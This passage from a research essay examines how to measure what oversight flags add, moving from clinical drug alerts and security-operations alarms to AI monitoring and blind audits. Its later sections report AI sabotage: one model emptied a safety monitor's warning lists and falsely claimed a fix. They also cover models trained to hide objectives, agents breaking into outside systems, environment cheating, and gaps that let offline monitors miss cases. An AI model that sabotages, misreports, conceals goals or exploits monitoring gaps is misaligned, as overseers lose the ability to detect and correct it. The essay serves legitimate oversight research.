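Reviewers' verdicts on whether overrides were appropriate vary just as widely. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, judged 45.4% of overrides appropriate across all interaction flags but only 0.5% for the most serious interactions. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

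Whether an override was appropriate is also separate from whether the flag was redundant. Suppose a doctor reads a flag about a drug interaction, decides the benefit outweighs the risk, and orders extra blood tests. The override is appropriate whether or not the doctor already knew about the interaction, but the flag added something only if the doctor didn't know.

### What security analysts mean by a false positive

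In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres in Britain, Bulgaria and India. The figure in the title comes from one lead analyst and isn't an average. The analyst said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". One survey respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts they investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

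Interviewees also used "false positive" to mean very different things. An incident responder in Bulgaria said that many alarms were benign triggers, which correctly detect an event with a legitimate cause. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers account for most of the 99%. This is plausible, but they relied on interviewees' impressions and did not count alarms.

Recognising a benign trigger often takes knowledge that has little to do with computer security. One interviewee's customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. An analyst who knows what the customer sells can dismiss the alarm in seconds, but nobody can switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

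Without that local knowledge, a harmless event can take up a lot of time. Another interviewee's team noticed a huge amount of unusual network traffic and asked the networking staff at the next desks, who couldn't explain it. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling either team. If the analysts had known about the installation, the flag would have been redundant. Because they didn't, it alerted them to a real change in the network, though not one they needed to defend against.

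Five of the seven centres were contractors that monitored other organisations' networks, so they depended on what their customers chose to tell them. Some customers' network diagrams were classified, so certain analysts would never see them. The contractors also had reasons to pass on doubtful alarms, since analysts feared looking incompetent or incurring fines if they missed something. One engineer said that customers who already knew about an event would call the alarm a false positive. Some correct but redundant flags therefore end up in the statistics as errors by the tool.

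Either the contractor or the customer may be the one who knows more beforehand, depending on the event. One interviewee described asking customers whether they had changed a server that had gone quiet, and said the customers had to go and check.

Local knowledge can also lead people to dismiss flags they need, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they treated correct flags on flawed training environments as false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues recount a more damaging case from 2013, when attackers stole card data from the American retailer Target. A detection tool flagged the malware and the security team in Bangalore passed the alert on, but the team in Minneapolis took no action. The reason is unclear, but Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have distrusted the tool.

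### Correct decisions with wrong explanations

Interviews record how analysts say they decide, which may differ from how they do decide. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese compared the two in a field exercise with 12 full-time analysts at a security operations centre in the German-speaking countries (*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026). Each analyst had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from the centre, using their usual tools, and to explain each decision in writing. The cases were several weeks old so that the analysts would not remember them.

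The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 instances (83%) but gave an adequate explanation in only 22 of those 60. Results varied widely by case. All 12 analysts correctly dismissed alarms caused by the centre's own scheduled scan for weaknesses, and eight could explain why, because the scanner was listed in the organisation's equipment database. Eleven correctly dismissed traffic from software developers, but only one could say why it was harmless. Some of the others confirmed that they had relied on a sense that it looked normal.

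Analysts who can't say why they dismissed a flag probably can't reliably say how much of what they knew came from it. Many participants complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the equipment database. Confidence was also a poor guide to performance. One participant who expressed high confidence finished in 18 minutes without looking at the detailed fields and was among the three weakest performers.

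The scoring was strict, however, because an explanation had to show an understanding of the cause or be useful to another analyst. Participants had about five minutes per case, so some may have known more than they wrote. One of the six answers is also in doubt, because the paper lists an alarm about routine Windows traffic as false but adds in a footnote that the machine should never have produced it. The numbers are small and come from a single centre, so they are better read as a warning about stated reasons than as an estimate of how often those reasons are wrong.

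The participants could not use AI, which was not part of the centre's normal work, and only two of the 20 people surveyed by Alahmadi and colleagues reported using machine-learning tools. Neither study can therefore show how analysts judge flags that an AI system has already sorted and explained. Such explanations might make it even harder for analysts to separate what they had worked out from what they had just read.

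### How far to trust "I already knew"

People who learn how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The providers in Philadelphia reported what they had thought "at the time of the alert", but they could answer hours later, when new test results might have come back. Even without new results, some of the 40% may have started to suspect sepsis only because they had seen the flag. Hindsight is a weaker explanation for the gap between providers and nurses, because both groups answered after similar delays. However, providers may have had more reason to say they had suspected sepsis, because they were responsible for diagnosing it.

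A flag can also influence people without their noticing. In the chest X-ray experiment, researchers detected the AI's influence on radiologists by comparing their probability estimates, not by asking whether it had changed their minds. A doctor whose estimate of the chance of sepsis rises from 30% to 40% after a flag might honestly say in a survey that their view had not changed. If the flag led them to order a blood test earlier, they might attribute that decision to their own judgement.

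Override logs have a different weakness, because the people filling them in want to get on with something else. When a menu interrupts a prescription, doctors mostly choose the option that is quickest or least likely to cause trouble. The logs can therefore understate or overstate how often doctors already knew about a problem. A doctor who knew about a drug interaction may choose "no reason", and one who didn't may choose "previously reviewed".

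These errors don't all bias self-reports in the same direction, so they can't be corrected simply. Self-reports are still useful for learning what kinds of knowledge overseers have and why a flag might irritate them. For example, an accuracy table would not have shown that a shop's furniture was setting off attack alarms. But self-reports are poor evidence of what share of flags were redundant.

### Recording suspicion before the flag appears

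To avoid hindsight bias, a survey would have to ask overseers how likely they think a problem is before they see the flag. For a small random sample of cases, the software could hold the flag back for a few seconds while it asks, then show the flag and ask again. The Riyadh hospitals generated about 143,000 drug flags a month, so asking about one in a thousand would produce roughly 140 pairs of answers a month with little extra work for any one doctor.

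A nurse who is asked how likely sepsis is will look harder at the patient, and could soon learn that the question means a flag is coming. The software would therefore have to show the same question for some patients without flags. Those answers would also show how often staff suspect sepsis when the tool hasn't flagged it.

A log that people fill in after seeing a flag could at least offer separate choices for "I knew and had already acted", "I suspected it", "I didn't know", "I don't believe this flag" and "no time to answer". If each took one click and the order changed at random, the same option wouldn't always be the quickest to choose. A large share of "no time" answers would be frustrating, but more informative than as many invented reasons.

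Researchers could then check some of the answers against the record. If a prescriber claims to have already been monitoring a patient, the record should show a test ordered before the flag appeared. Kamran and colleagues had to treat such orders as a general sign of suspicion, but here an order would only need to confirm one specific claim. A missing order would count against a claim to have acted, but not against a claim to have only suspected something. In security, the log could include a field for the harmless cause, such as the name of the server that ran the scan, so that a colleague can verify it and notice when it no longer applies.

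A survey also needs to follow up some of the people who don't respond. Answers from even 30 randomly chosen non-responders in Philadelphia would have narrowed the 12% to 82% range considerably. Still, an honest answer given before the flag covers only what the person suspects at that moment, not what they would have noticed an hour later.

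## Counting what only the tool found in security and AI monitoring

An evaluator can compare the real problems that the tool flagged with those that people or other tools found without it, instead of asking overseers what they suspected. The problems that only the tool flagged are its possible unique catches.

If A is the tool's list and B is the other list, the share of the tool's findings that are new is

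$$\text{new share} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

where A∖B means everything in A that is not in B. The evaluator first has to confirm that the entries are real and find out which list had each one first. Neither list includes the problems that everybody missed.

### Threat feeds that hardly overlap

Security researchers have used this design to compare threat-intelligence feeds. A feed is a regularly updated list of internet addresses, domain names or files that its publisher has linked to attacks. Security teams load feeds into their detection tools, which flag any listed item that appears on the network. A team that already has one feed will want to know how much a second would add.

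*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses over nearly eight months, grouping them by the type of threat they covered. Among addresses that scan the internet for weak points, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses that try to guess passwords, and over 97% for each of the other four types.

One small feed of about 10,000 password-guessing addresses was an exception. A much larger feed contained 93% of its addresses and had usually listed them first, so a team with the larger feed would have gained little from the smaller one. When the formula is applied to the larger feed against the smaller one, the new share is about 98%, because the shared addresses were a tiny part of the larger feed. A new share can therefore be high simply because a long list is compared with a short one.

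Expensive feeds also overlap very little. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) studied two leading vendors of such services, which cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% of the files, 2.8% of the internet addresses and 4.0% of the domain names linked to these groups appeared in both feeds.

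In a separate comparison covering five months, the two vendors' lists shared 44 entries. That was 13% of one list and 1.3% of the other, which implies lists of about 340 and 3,400 entries. Even if every entry on the shorter list had also been on the longer one, the shared entries would have made up only 10% of the longer list. The difference in length therefore explains some of the low overlap, but not why the longer list lacked 87% of the entries on the shorter one.

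When both vendors listed the same item, the later listing came more than a month after the earlier one on average. This average is rough because it rests on only 44 shared entries, but a month is a long delay for a team trying to stop an attack. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) cites a survey in which only 52% of respondents were satisfied with how promptly their intelligence arrived.

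### New information or noise

If feeds hardly overlap, each may be catching a small share of a very large number of attacks, or many of their entries may be mistakes. An evaluator needs evidence from outside the feeds to find out which.

Li and colleagues had such evidence for scanning from a network telescope, a large block of mostly unused internet addresses where much of the incoming traffic comes from machines that are scanning the internet. Over three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The feeds listed about 425,000 addresses in that time, 85% of which the telescope had also recorded. Most of the entries were therefore real, but the feeds together covered less than 2% of the scanners, so low overlap in this category was mainly a sign of poor coverage.

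Feeds vary widely around the average. The scanning feed with the highest share of unique entries (96%) also had the lowest share of addresses recorded by the telescope (8%). Those entries could be mistakes, or they could belong to attackers who choose their targets carefully and never touch the telescope. A buyer who ranked feeds by share of unique entries would put this one first without knowing which explanation was right.

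Facebook's feed of malicious files raises the same question. Over 99.99% of its roughly 944,000 entries appeared in no other feed. Li and colleagues looked up a sample on VirusTotal, which runs files through more than 70 antivirus scanners. VirusTotal had a record of about half the sampled files, but no scanner had marked those as malicious. Li and colleagues suggest that the feed may focus on threats to Facebook's own users, such as malicious browser extensions, which ordinary scanners could miss.

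When unique entries are checked against other people's tools, a real entry that nobody else knows about will fail. If a scanner recognises an entry, it is probably real, but somebody else knows about it too. *TIBlender* (2026), on software that collects signs of attacks from social media, deals with part of this problem by waiting. A week after the software had collected its entries from X, Telegram and Reddit, VirusTotal's scanners detected all but about 1.5% of them, which is good evidence that most were real.

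The result is weaker evidence that the software was early. Of the 1,126 entries that also appeared in six public feeds, the software found 18.7% before the feeds listed them. A team that already had the feeds would have gained nothing from the other four-fifths.

The new share also depends on what the other list contains. The customer's existing defences may still catch an entry that is missing from a rival feed. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat, 2022) makes a more useful comparison, between existing detection services and a list of malicious domains shared by a large community. The services already covered 58.4% of the domains when the community listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The community therefore added most on a new subject that existing services had not caught up with.

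New entries also take time to deal with. The 14 security professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed worried less about missing attacks than about wasting analysts' time, and they valued small, carefully edited feeds. This seems reasonable, because a unique entry is useless if nobody has time to investigate the flags it triggers.

### Counting attacks instead of list entries

A count of entries gives thousands of trivial scanners more weight than a single warning of a serious attack. In *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) counted attacks instead. They checked which kinds of public source had published something linked to each of 54 confirmed attacks on hospitals, power companies and other essential services. They also checked 12 comparison cases, mostly serious software flaws,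 with no reported harm within 180 days, and a source that warned about everything would do badly on these.

The table's last column gives the number of attacks each source adds when a team picks sources one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most.

| Source | Attacks covered alone (of 54) | Comparison cases covered (of 12) | Attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by security companies | 42 | 4 | 42 |
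| US-CERT alerts (American government) | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| MalwareBazaar (shared malware samples) | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| CERT-UA (Ukrainian government) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CISA's list of exploited flaws and joint advisories | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The order in which the analysis counts its sources affects how much credit each one gets. Security companies' research comes first and gets credit for all 42 of its attacks. But the other seven kinds of source covered 38 attacks between them, and someone who had already read those would learn of only 16 more from the companies' research.

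A source that adds only one attack may still be worth having. Publications from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a US health-payments company. CISA had issued a joint warning about the attackers 64 days before the attack.

The five sources in the table cover all 54 attacks, but they may cover a smaller share of future attacks, because the study left out any attack that no public source had published a sign of by the day it happened. The study also counts what sources published, some of it after the attack, and doesn't measure whether any security team read it in time.

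### OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports

AI companies can likewise compare what their monitors flag with what their employees report. OpenAI's offline monitor uses its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read the written reasoning and actions of the company's internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as other cases.

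The additional cases are the best public evidence that such a monitor finds problems that people have missed. They cannot be counted as 1,000 such finds, because an alert is not a confirmed problem and employees had already reported some of the cases. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, so its ability to find severe problems that employees miss is also untested. OpenAI says it has not yet detected any real sabotage or scheming by these agents.

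The perfect match with employees' reports is harder to interpret, partly because its significance depends on how many reports there were. If employees had reported 20 cases, a monitor that catches only 86% of such cases would catch all 20 about one time in 20. If they had reported three, a monitor that catches only 37% would catch all three about as often.

Collecting more reports would not resolve GovAI's objection that employees may catch only obvious cases. An employee is most likely to notice an agent that deletes the wrong files or ignores a clear instruction, and a monitor should catch such cases easily too. Even 1,000 matches of this kind would be little evidence that the monitor could catch an agent that quietly did its work badly.

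### Estimating how many cases nobody found

Ecologists have a method for estimating a total from two incomplete counts, called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake. For two lists of problems, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

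where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of problems on both.

Suppose staff report 20 real cases and the monitor finds 60, including all 20 that staff reported. The estimated total is 20 × 60 / 20 = 60, so the monitor seems to have found every case. The formula gives this result because it treats the staff's cases as a fair sample of all cases, and the monitor caught all 20 of those.

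Now suppose 200 subtle cases escaped both the staff and the monitor. None of the three numbers in the formula changes, so the estimate is still 60. The true total is 260, and the monitor has found only 23% of the cases.

| Situation | Staff found | Monitor found | Both found | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other cases exist | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 subtle cases escape both | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 260 |
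| Monitor finds 20 of the subtle cases | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 260 |
| Staff find 5 of the subtle cases and the monitor finds none | 25 | 60 | 20 | 75 | 260 |

When one list contains the whole of the other, the estimate equals the length of the longer list. A monitor that flags everything employees report will therefore always seem to have missed nothing. Only the last row shows any sign of a problem, because the staff found five cases that the monitor did not, and even there the estimate is far too low.

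The method works if the two searches are independent and every case is equally easy to find. Neither is likely when an employee and a monitor look at the same agent's work and both notice the obvious cases. This makes the estimate too low.

With threat feeds, by contrast, the formula probably overestimates the total. The two vendors that Bouwman and colleagues compared over five months had about 3,700 entries between them, and the formula gives a total of about 26,000. If the vendors were watching different attackers, or if their lists contained mistakes, few entries would match and the estimate would be too high. These figures therefore don't establish that the vendors missed six-sevenths of the threats.

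A more direct approach is to read a random sample of the sessions that nobody flagged. This works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If 200 missed cases lie among 10 million sessions, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including any. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 sessions. At 50 a week, roughly the number Anthropic's reviewers read, that would take nearly 60 years. It is more practical to plant known problems and count how many the monitor finds, although planted problems may differ from real ones.

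### From a flag to a human reviewer

OpenAI and Anthropic already test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but GovAI criticizes it for not publishing how often they reach a person. Later filters can discard a case the monitor flagged correctly.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

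1. The share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. The share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human reviewers.
3. The share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate.
4. The time between an attack and its detection.

It also recommends making synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks that companies fear, since the results mean little otherwise.

Multiplying the first three figures gives a rough chance that someone will act on an attack. If a company monitors 95% of outputs, sends reviewers 80% of the attacks in those outputs, and the reviewers escalate 70% of what they receive, the chance is about 53%, though the monitor's flag rate could be much higher.

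*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's disclosures, that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000, so the process that chooses those 50 matters as much as the monitors do. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions went to further review.

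These numbers also limit what a count of unique catches can show. If a monitor correctly flags a problem that no employee has noticed, but the transcript is not among the 50, nobody will confirm the catch, so it won't be counted or help anyone.

Some transcripts never reach a monitor. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, explains that Anthropic checks some internal traffic in full and samples other traffic at various rates. In a pilot assessment described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found larger gaps. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, its coding tool, and it missed all work that agents had handed to other agents. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents.

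OpenAI says its monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, developers do not disclose what share of all their internal agent activity they monitor.

GovAI's figures would show how well a monitoring system works overall, but not how much it adds to what employees notice. To show that, a company would also have to publish how many confirmed problems its employees reported, how many the monitor flagged, and how many were found by both.

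### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's searches for break-ins during security tests show how much a count of unique catches depends on when it starts. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. An AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts and missed some. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. When they scanned the missing transcripts, they found a fourth incident, from January.

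Apparently nobody at the company had noticed these incidents before the scans, so all four were probably unique catches. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review in the second. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, so it made no unique catches at that level.

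Finding all four known incidents does not prove that the search is reliable, because a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The four were also an easy test, because Anthropic knew about them from earlier automated scans, just as OpenAI knew about the cases its employees had been able to spot.

If the search's true detection rate for such incidents is 70%, it would miss a single further incident 30% of the time, but would miss all of five only about once in 400 times. The result therefore makes it unlikely that there were many more incidents like the known ones, though the search could have missed one or two.

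That calculation assumes that the search misses each incident independently of the others. If the incidents share a feature that makes Claude overlook them, it could miss all five as easily as one. The first stage also looked only for signs of internet access. Transcripts of a model damaging Anthropic's own research without going online could have been among the 98% that this stage screened out, so the search provides almost no reassurance about that kind of harm.

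Anthropic found such a weakness when it tested newer monitors on the incidents. The monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. But the new offline monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harming nobody. The large search found this incident, perhaps because the search started from signs of internet access rather than the model's account of what it was doing.

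### Correct flags that reviewers rejected

The count includes a unique catch only if a person accepts that it is real, so it would have left out the correct flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed. Those flags were about flaws in training environments, such as tasks on which a model could score well by cheating.

A reviewer can make such a mistake by reasoning sensibly from a wrong starting belief. Suppose a flag is 20 times as likely on a flawed environment as on a sound one. A reviewer who thinks that 2% of environments are flawed should conclude that a flagged one has a 29% chance of being flawed, and might decide to leave it alone. If 10% are actually flawed, the chance is 69%. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them. If reviewers had expected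 far fewer flaws, they would have discounted information that they needed.

Anthropic has not published what the reviewers believed, and they may have been too busy. By the spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on every flagged one. It also wants to make the monitors more precise, which suggests that many of the flags were wrong.

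Reviewers are likely to doubt unique catches most, because no employee has reported the same problem. Suppose reviewers in the capture-recapture example accept the 20 cases that staff also reported but reject half of the 40 that only the monitor found. The company would record 20 unique catches instead of 40, and the estimated total would fall from 60 to 40.

Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. That should reduce how often problems that only the monitors found are dismissed, but unless the monitors make fewer mistakes, it will also delay more environments that have nothing wrong with them.

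## Blind audits of AI models with planted misbehaviour

Counts from monitors in daily use leave out problems that everybody missed, and they seldom include what reviewers expected before they read a flag. A researcher who plants a fault in a model can fill both gaps. The researcher knows which models are faulty and can therefore count the auditor's misses and false accusations exactly. The researcher also decides what the auditor knows at the start and which tools to provide.

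In a blind audit, or auditing game, researchers train some models to misbehave and hand them to auditors who don't know what the researchers planted. A human auditor can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic gives this as a reason for using AI agents as auditors, since an agent can repeat the same audit from scratch many times, with and without a given tool.

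### Anthropic's audit of three saboteurs

Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it for signs of misalignment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lighter version of that audit would notice a model that was sabotaging the company. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of Anthropic. To produce training examples, they instructed it to sabotage Anthropic's work and let it plan in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instructions and plans, and trained new models only on the resulting behaviour.

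One of the three saboteur models was trained on examples meant to cause maximum damage, and the other two on examples meant to be subtle, though some of those were blatant anyway. None was trained to evade an audit. When the most destructive one had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was fixed.

The audit began with Petri, an AI agent that tests a model in invented situations and scores each transcript for various kinds of bad behaviour. It used about 700 starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge all five models, which would have given him 0.7 seconds per transcript if he had read them all.

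| Model | Stood out in Petri's summary and average scores | Bowman's estimate that it was a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with inside knowledge only | No | Under 50% |
| Benign, also trained on documents about Claude's principles | No | Under 50% |
| Saboteur trained on maximum damage | Yes | Over 97% |
| Saboteur trained on subtle sabotage of coding and questions | No | Over 97% |
| Saboteur trained on subtle sabotage of coding and on documents describing its motives | No | Over 97% |

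Bowman classified all five models correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each model would manage that one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew there were three saboteurs and picked three at random. Bowman's findings, which included several examples of open sabotage by each saboteur, are stronger evidence than the score.

### How averaging hid the evidence

Petri's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but the evidence disappeared when the software combined thousands of them. The benign models also misbehaved erratically, more often than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, and this obscured the sabotage.

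An invented example shows how easily that can happen. Suppose 10 of a saboteur's 2,100 transcripts score 10 out of 10 and the rest average 2, while a benign model's transcripts average 2. The saboteur's overall average is 2.04. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone moves each average by about 0.04, so an auditor couldn't tell the two models apart by their averages. An auditor who sorted the transcripts by score and read the top 20 would see all ten cases of sabotage, provided few harmless transcripts scored as high.

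Bowman did roughly this. Many of the incriminating transcripts came from the top of the list for "unprompted bizarre behaviour", a category not directly connected to sabotage. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) makes a related argument about tools that answer questions about a model's internal state. An auditor looking for an unknown fault checks the most confident answers by hand, so they need a good ranking more than accurate probabilities.

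Using the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells as the baseline would not have made the averages reliable either. All three saboteurs stood out from it, but so did both benign models, so anyone using that comparison would have accused all five.

Auditors still need averages to detect a subtler kind of sabotage, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could and every failure looks like an honest mistake. If a model completed 70% of its tasks when it was capable of 75%, an auditor would need about 1,250 tasks from it, and as many from an honest version, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Treutlein and colleagues say they have not seen their auditing agents do this sort of investigation effectively.

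### No auditor without the tool

Petri's summary and averages alone exposed one saboteur, and Petri with Bowman exposed three, so the experiment measured what a human added to the tool. It did not measure how much Petri helps a human auditor, because no human audited the models without it.

That value was probably large. On coding sessions from Anthropic's customers, the two subtler saboteurs sabotaged openly in under 1% of replies. Someone reading one of these models' replies for two hours, at two minutes each, would have had less than a 45% chance of seeing any open sabotage. Someone who thought of testing the models on Anthropic's own code would have done better, because sabotage was more common there. A second auditor with two hours and an ordinary chat window would have given some idea of the difference. A proper estimate would need several auditors in each group, because auditors vary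 in skill.

### The 2025 audit for a hidden objective

An earlier Anthropic audit gave auditors different levels of access to a version of Claude with a hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. Researchers had taught it 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as scoring any recipe higher if it contained chocolate, and had then trained it to conceal the aim. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and samples of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it.

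With only four teams, the result is weak evidence that access mattered at all. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the fourth team. The design also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data, because every team with one had the other.

The successful methods included sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers found features that became active when the model was considering its hidden aim. Another method didn't need autoencoders. Researchers had the model write the user's next message, which sometimes revealed the aim because the model had learned to conceal it only when writing as the assistant.

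Later experiments with AI auditors help explain what the autoencoders contributed. Anthropic gave the same model to an agent that could converse with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second layer of software pooled the findings of many agents. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were important to the agent's success.

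However, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that agents using the autoencoder failed when it had not been trained on the data containing the planted documents. They suggest that such a tool may be an elaborate way of searching for incriminating documents. If so, an auditor who could already search the training data might gain little from it beyond some help in deciding what to search for.

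Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. They varied what else the auditing agent had:

- With no training data to search, agents with the new tool found the hidden aim 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.
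- With all the training data, agents also did better with the new tool than without it.
- With only the data from the first stage of training, where the planted documents were, plain search worked well and the new tool added nothing.

The tool therefore helped one auditor but was redundant for another, depending on what each could already look up. Agents with all the data also did worse than agents with only the first-stage data, because they suspected that the misalignment came from later stages of training and mostly searched there.

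These results come with two reservations. The new tool started as a copy of the faulty model, so it may have carried over some knowledge of the planted documents. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from a model's internal activity, because the old scheme undervalued it. Agents relying on conversation could not supply such evidence, so part of the gap between 3% and 12% could reflect the change in marking.

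### AuditBench and tools that make an auditor worse

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison so far. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russian interests, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always converse with the model and had one extra tool in most conditions. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

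| Extra tool | Success rate | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | |
| A helper model writes opening passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| A helper model writes the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Summaries of Petri's highest-scoring transcripts | 30.9% | −4.6 |
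| Changes to the target's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The January audit lacked the changes shown in the last column, which measure each tool's realised benefit as defined in the theory section. The negative numbers must therefore come from how the agent used the tools. The models that researchers had nudged towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed those false leads.

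Petri did poorly, which is surprising after its success in January. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and many of their questions were about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri did help with some faults. In 41 of 64 attempts, agents with the summaries identified models that give way to users who are wrong, compared with 17 for agents without them. But they identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 for agents without the summaries. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer chances for serious sabotage, which suited the January models much better than these.

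Some tools found evidence that the agent then failed to use. In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent could have made the target continue plain text, it never did. When a helper model wrote the passages instead, the same technique became the best in the study. A stronger auditor might narrow the gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and well behind the best of late 2026, but it might also find more through conversation alone and so need the tools less.

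The training method mattered as much as the tool. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and these were the easiest to audit. Others had learned it from example conversations and were then trained not to confess, using the more effective of two methods. On those models, nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. An evaluation that used only the easier models would have been very misleading about what the tools add.

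In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later used AuditBench to test another tool, a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned to do. They trained the add-on using hundreds of other models with known planted behaviours. Agents with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internal workings. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so it is unclear whether the add-on is better.

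AuditBench doesn't measure false accusations, because every model in it has a planted fault and the agent gets ten guesses. A tool that led the agent to guess more wildly could raise the success rate without helping an auditor decide whether to block a release.

### What a model's own explanation already gives away

An auditor who can ask a model why it did something may not need to look inside it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Some models also learned to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions.

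When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were false or missing, the best tools, which trace how strongly each input affects the decision, improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Several other tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a tool can add:

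$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here Y is the decision to predict, W is the tool's output, D is the set of decisions already seen, V is the model's explanation and X is the new case. The term I is the conditional mutual information from the theory section, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the tool is redundant, I and the gain are both zero. Even an auditor who makes ideal use of the tool needs at least 0.005 nats of new information to gain five percentage points.

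### Planted faults and natural ones

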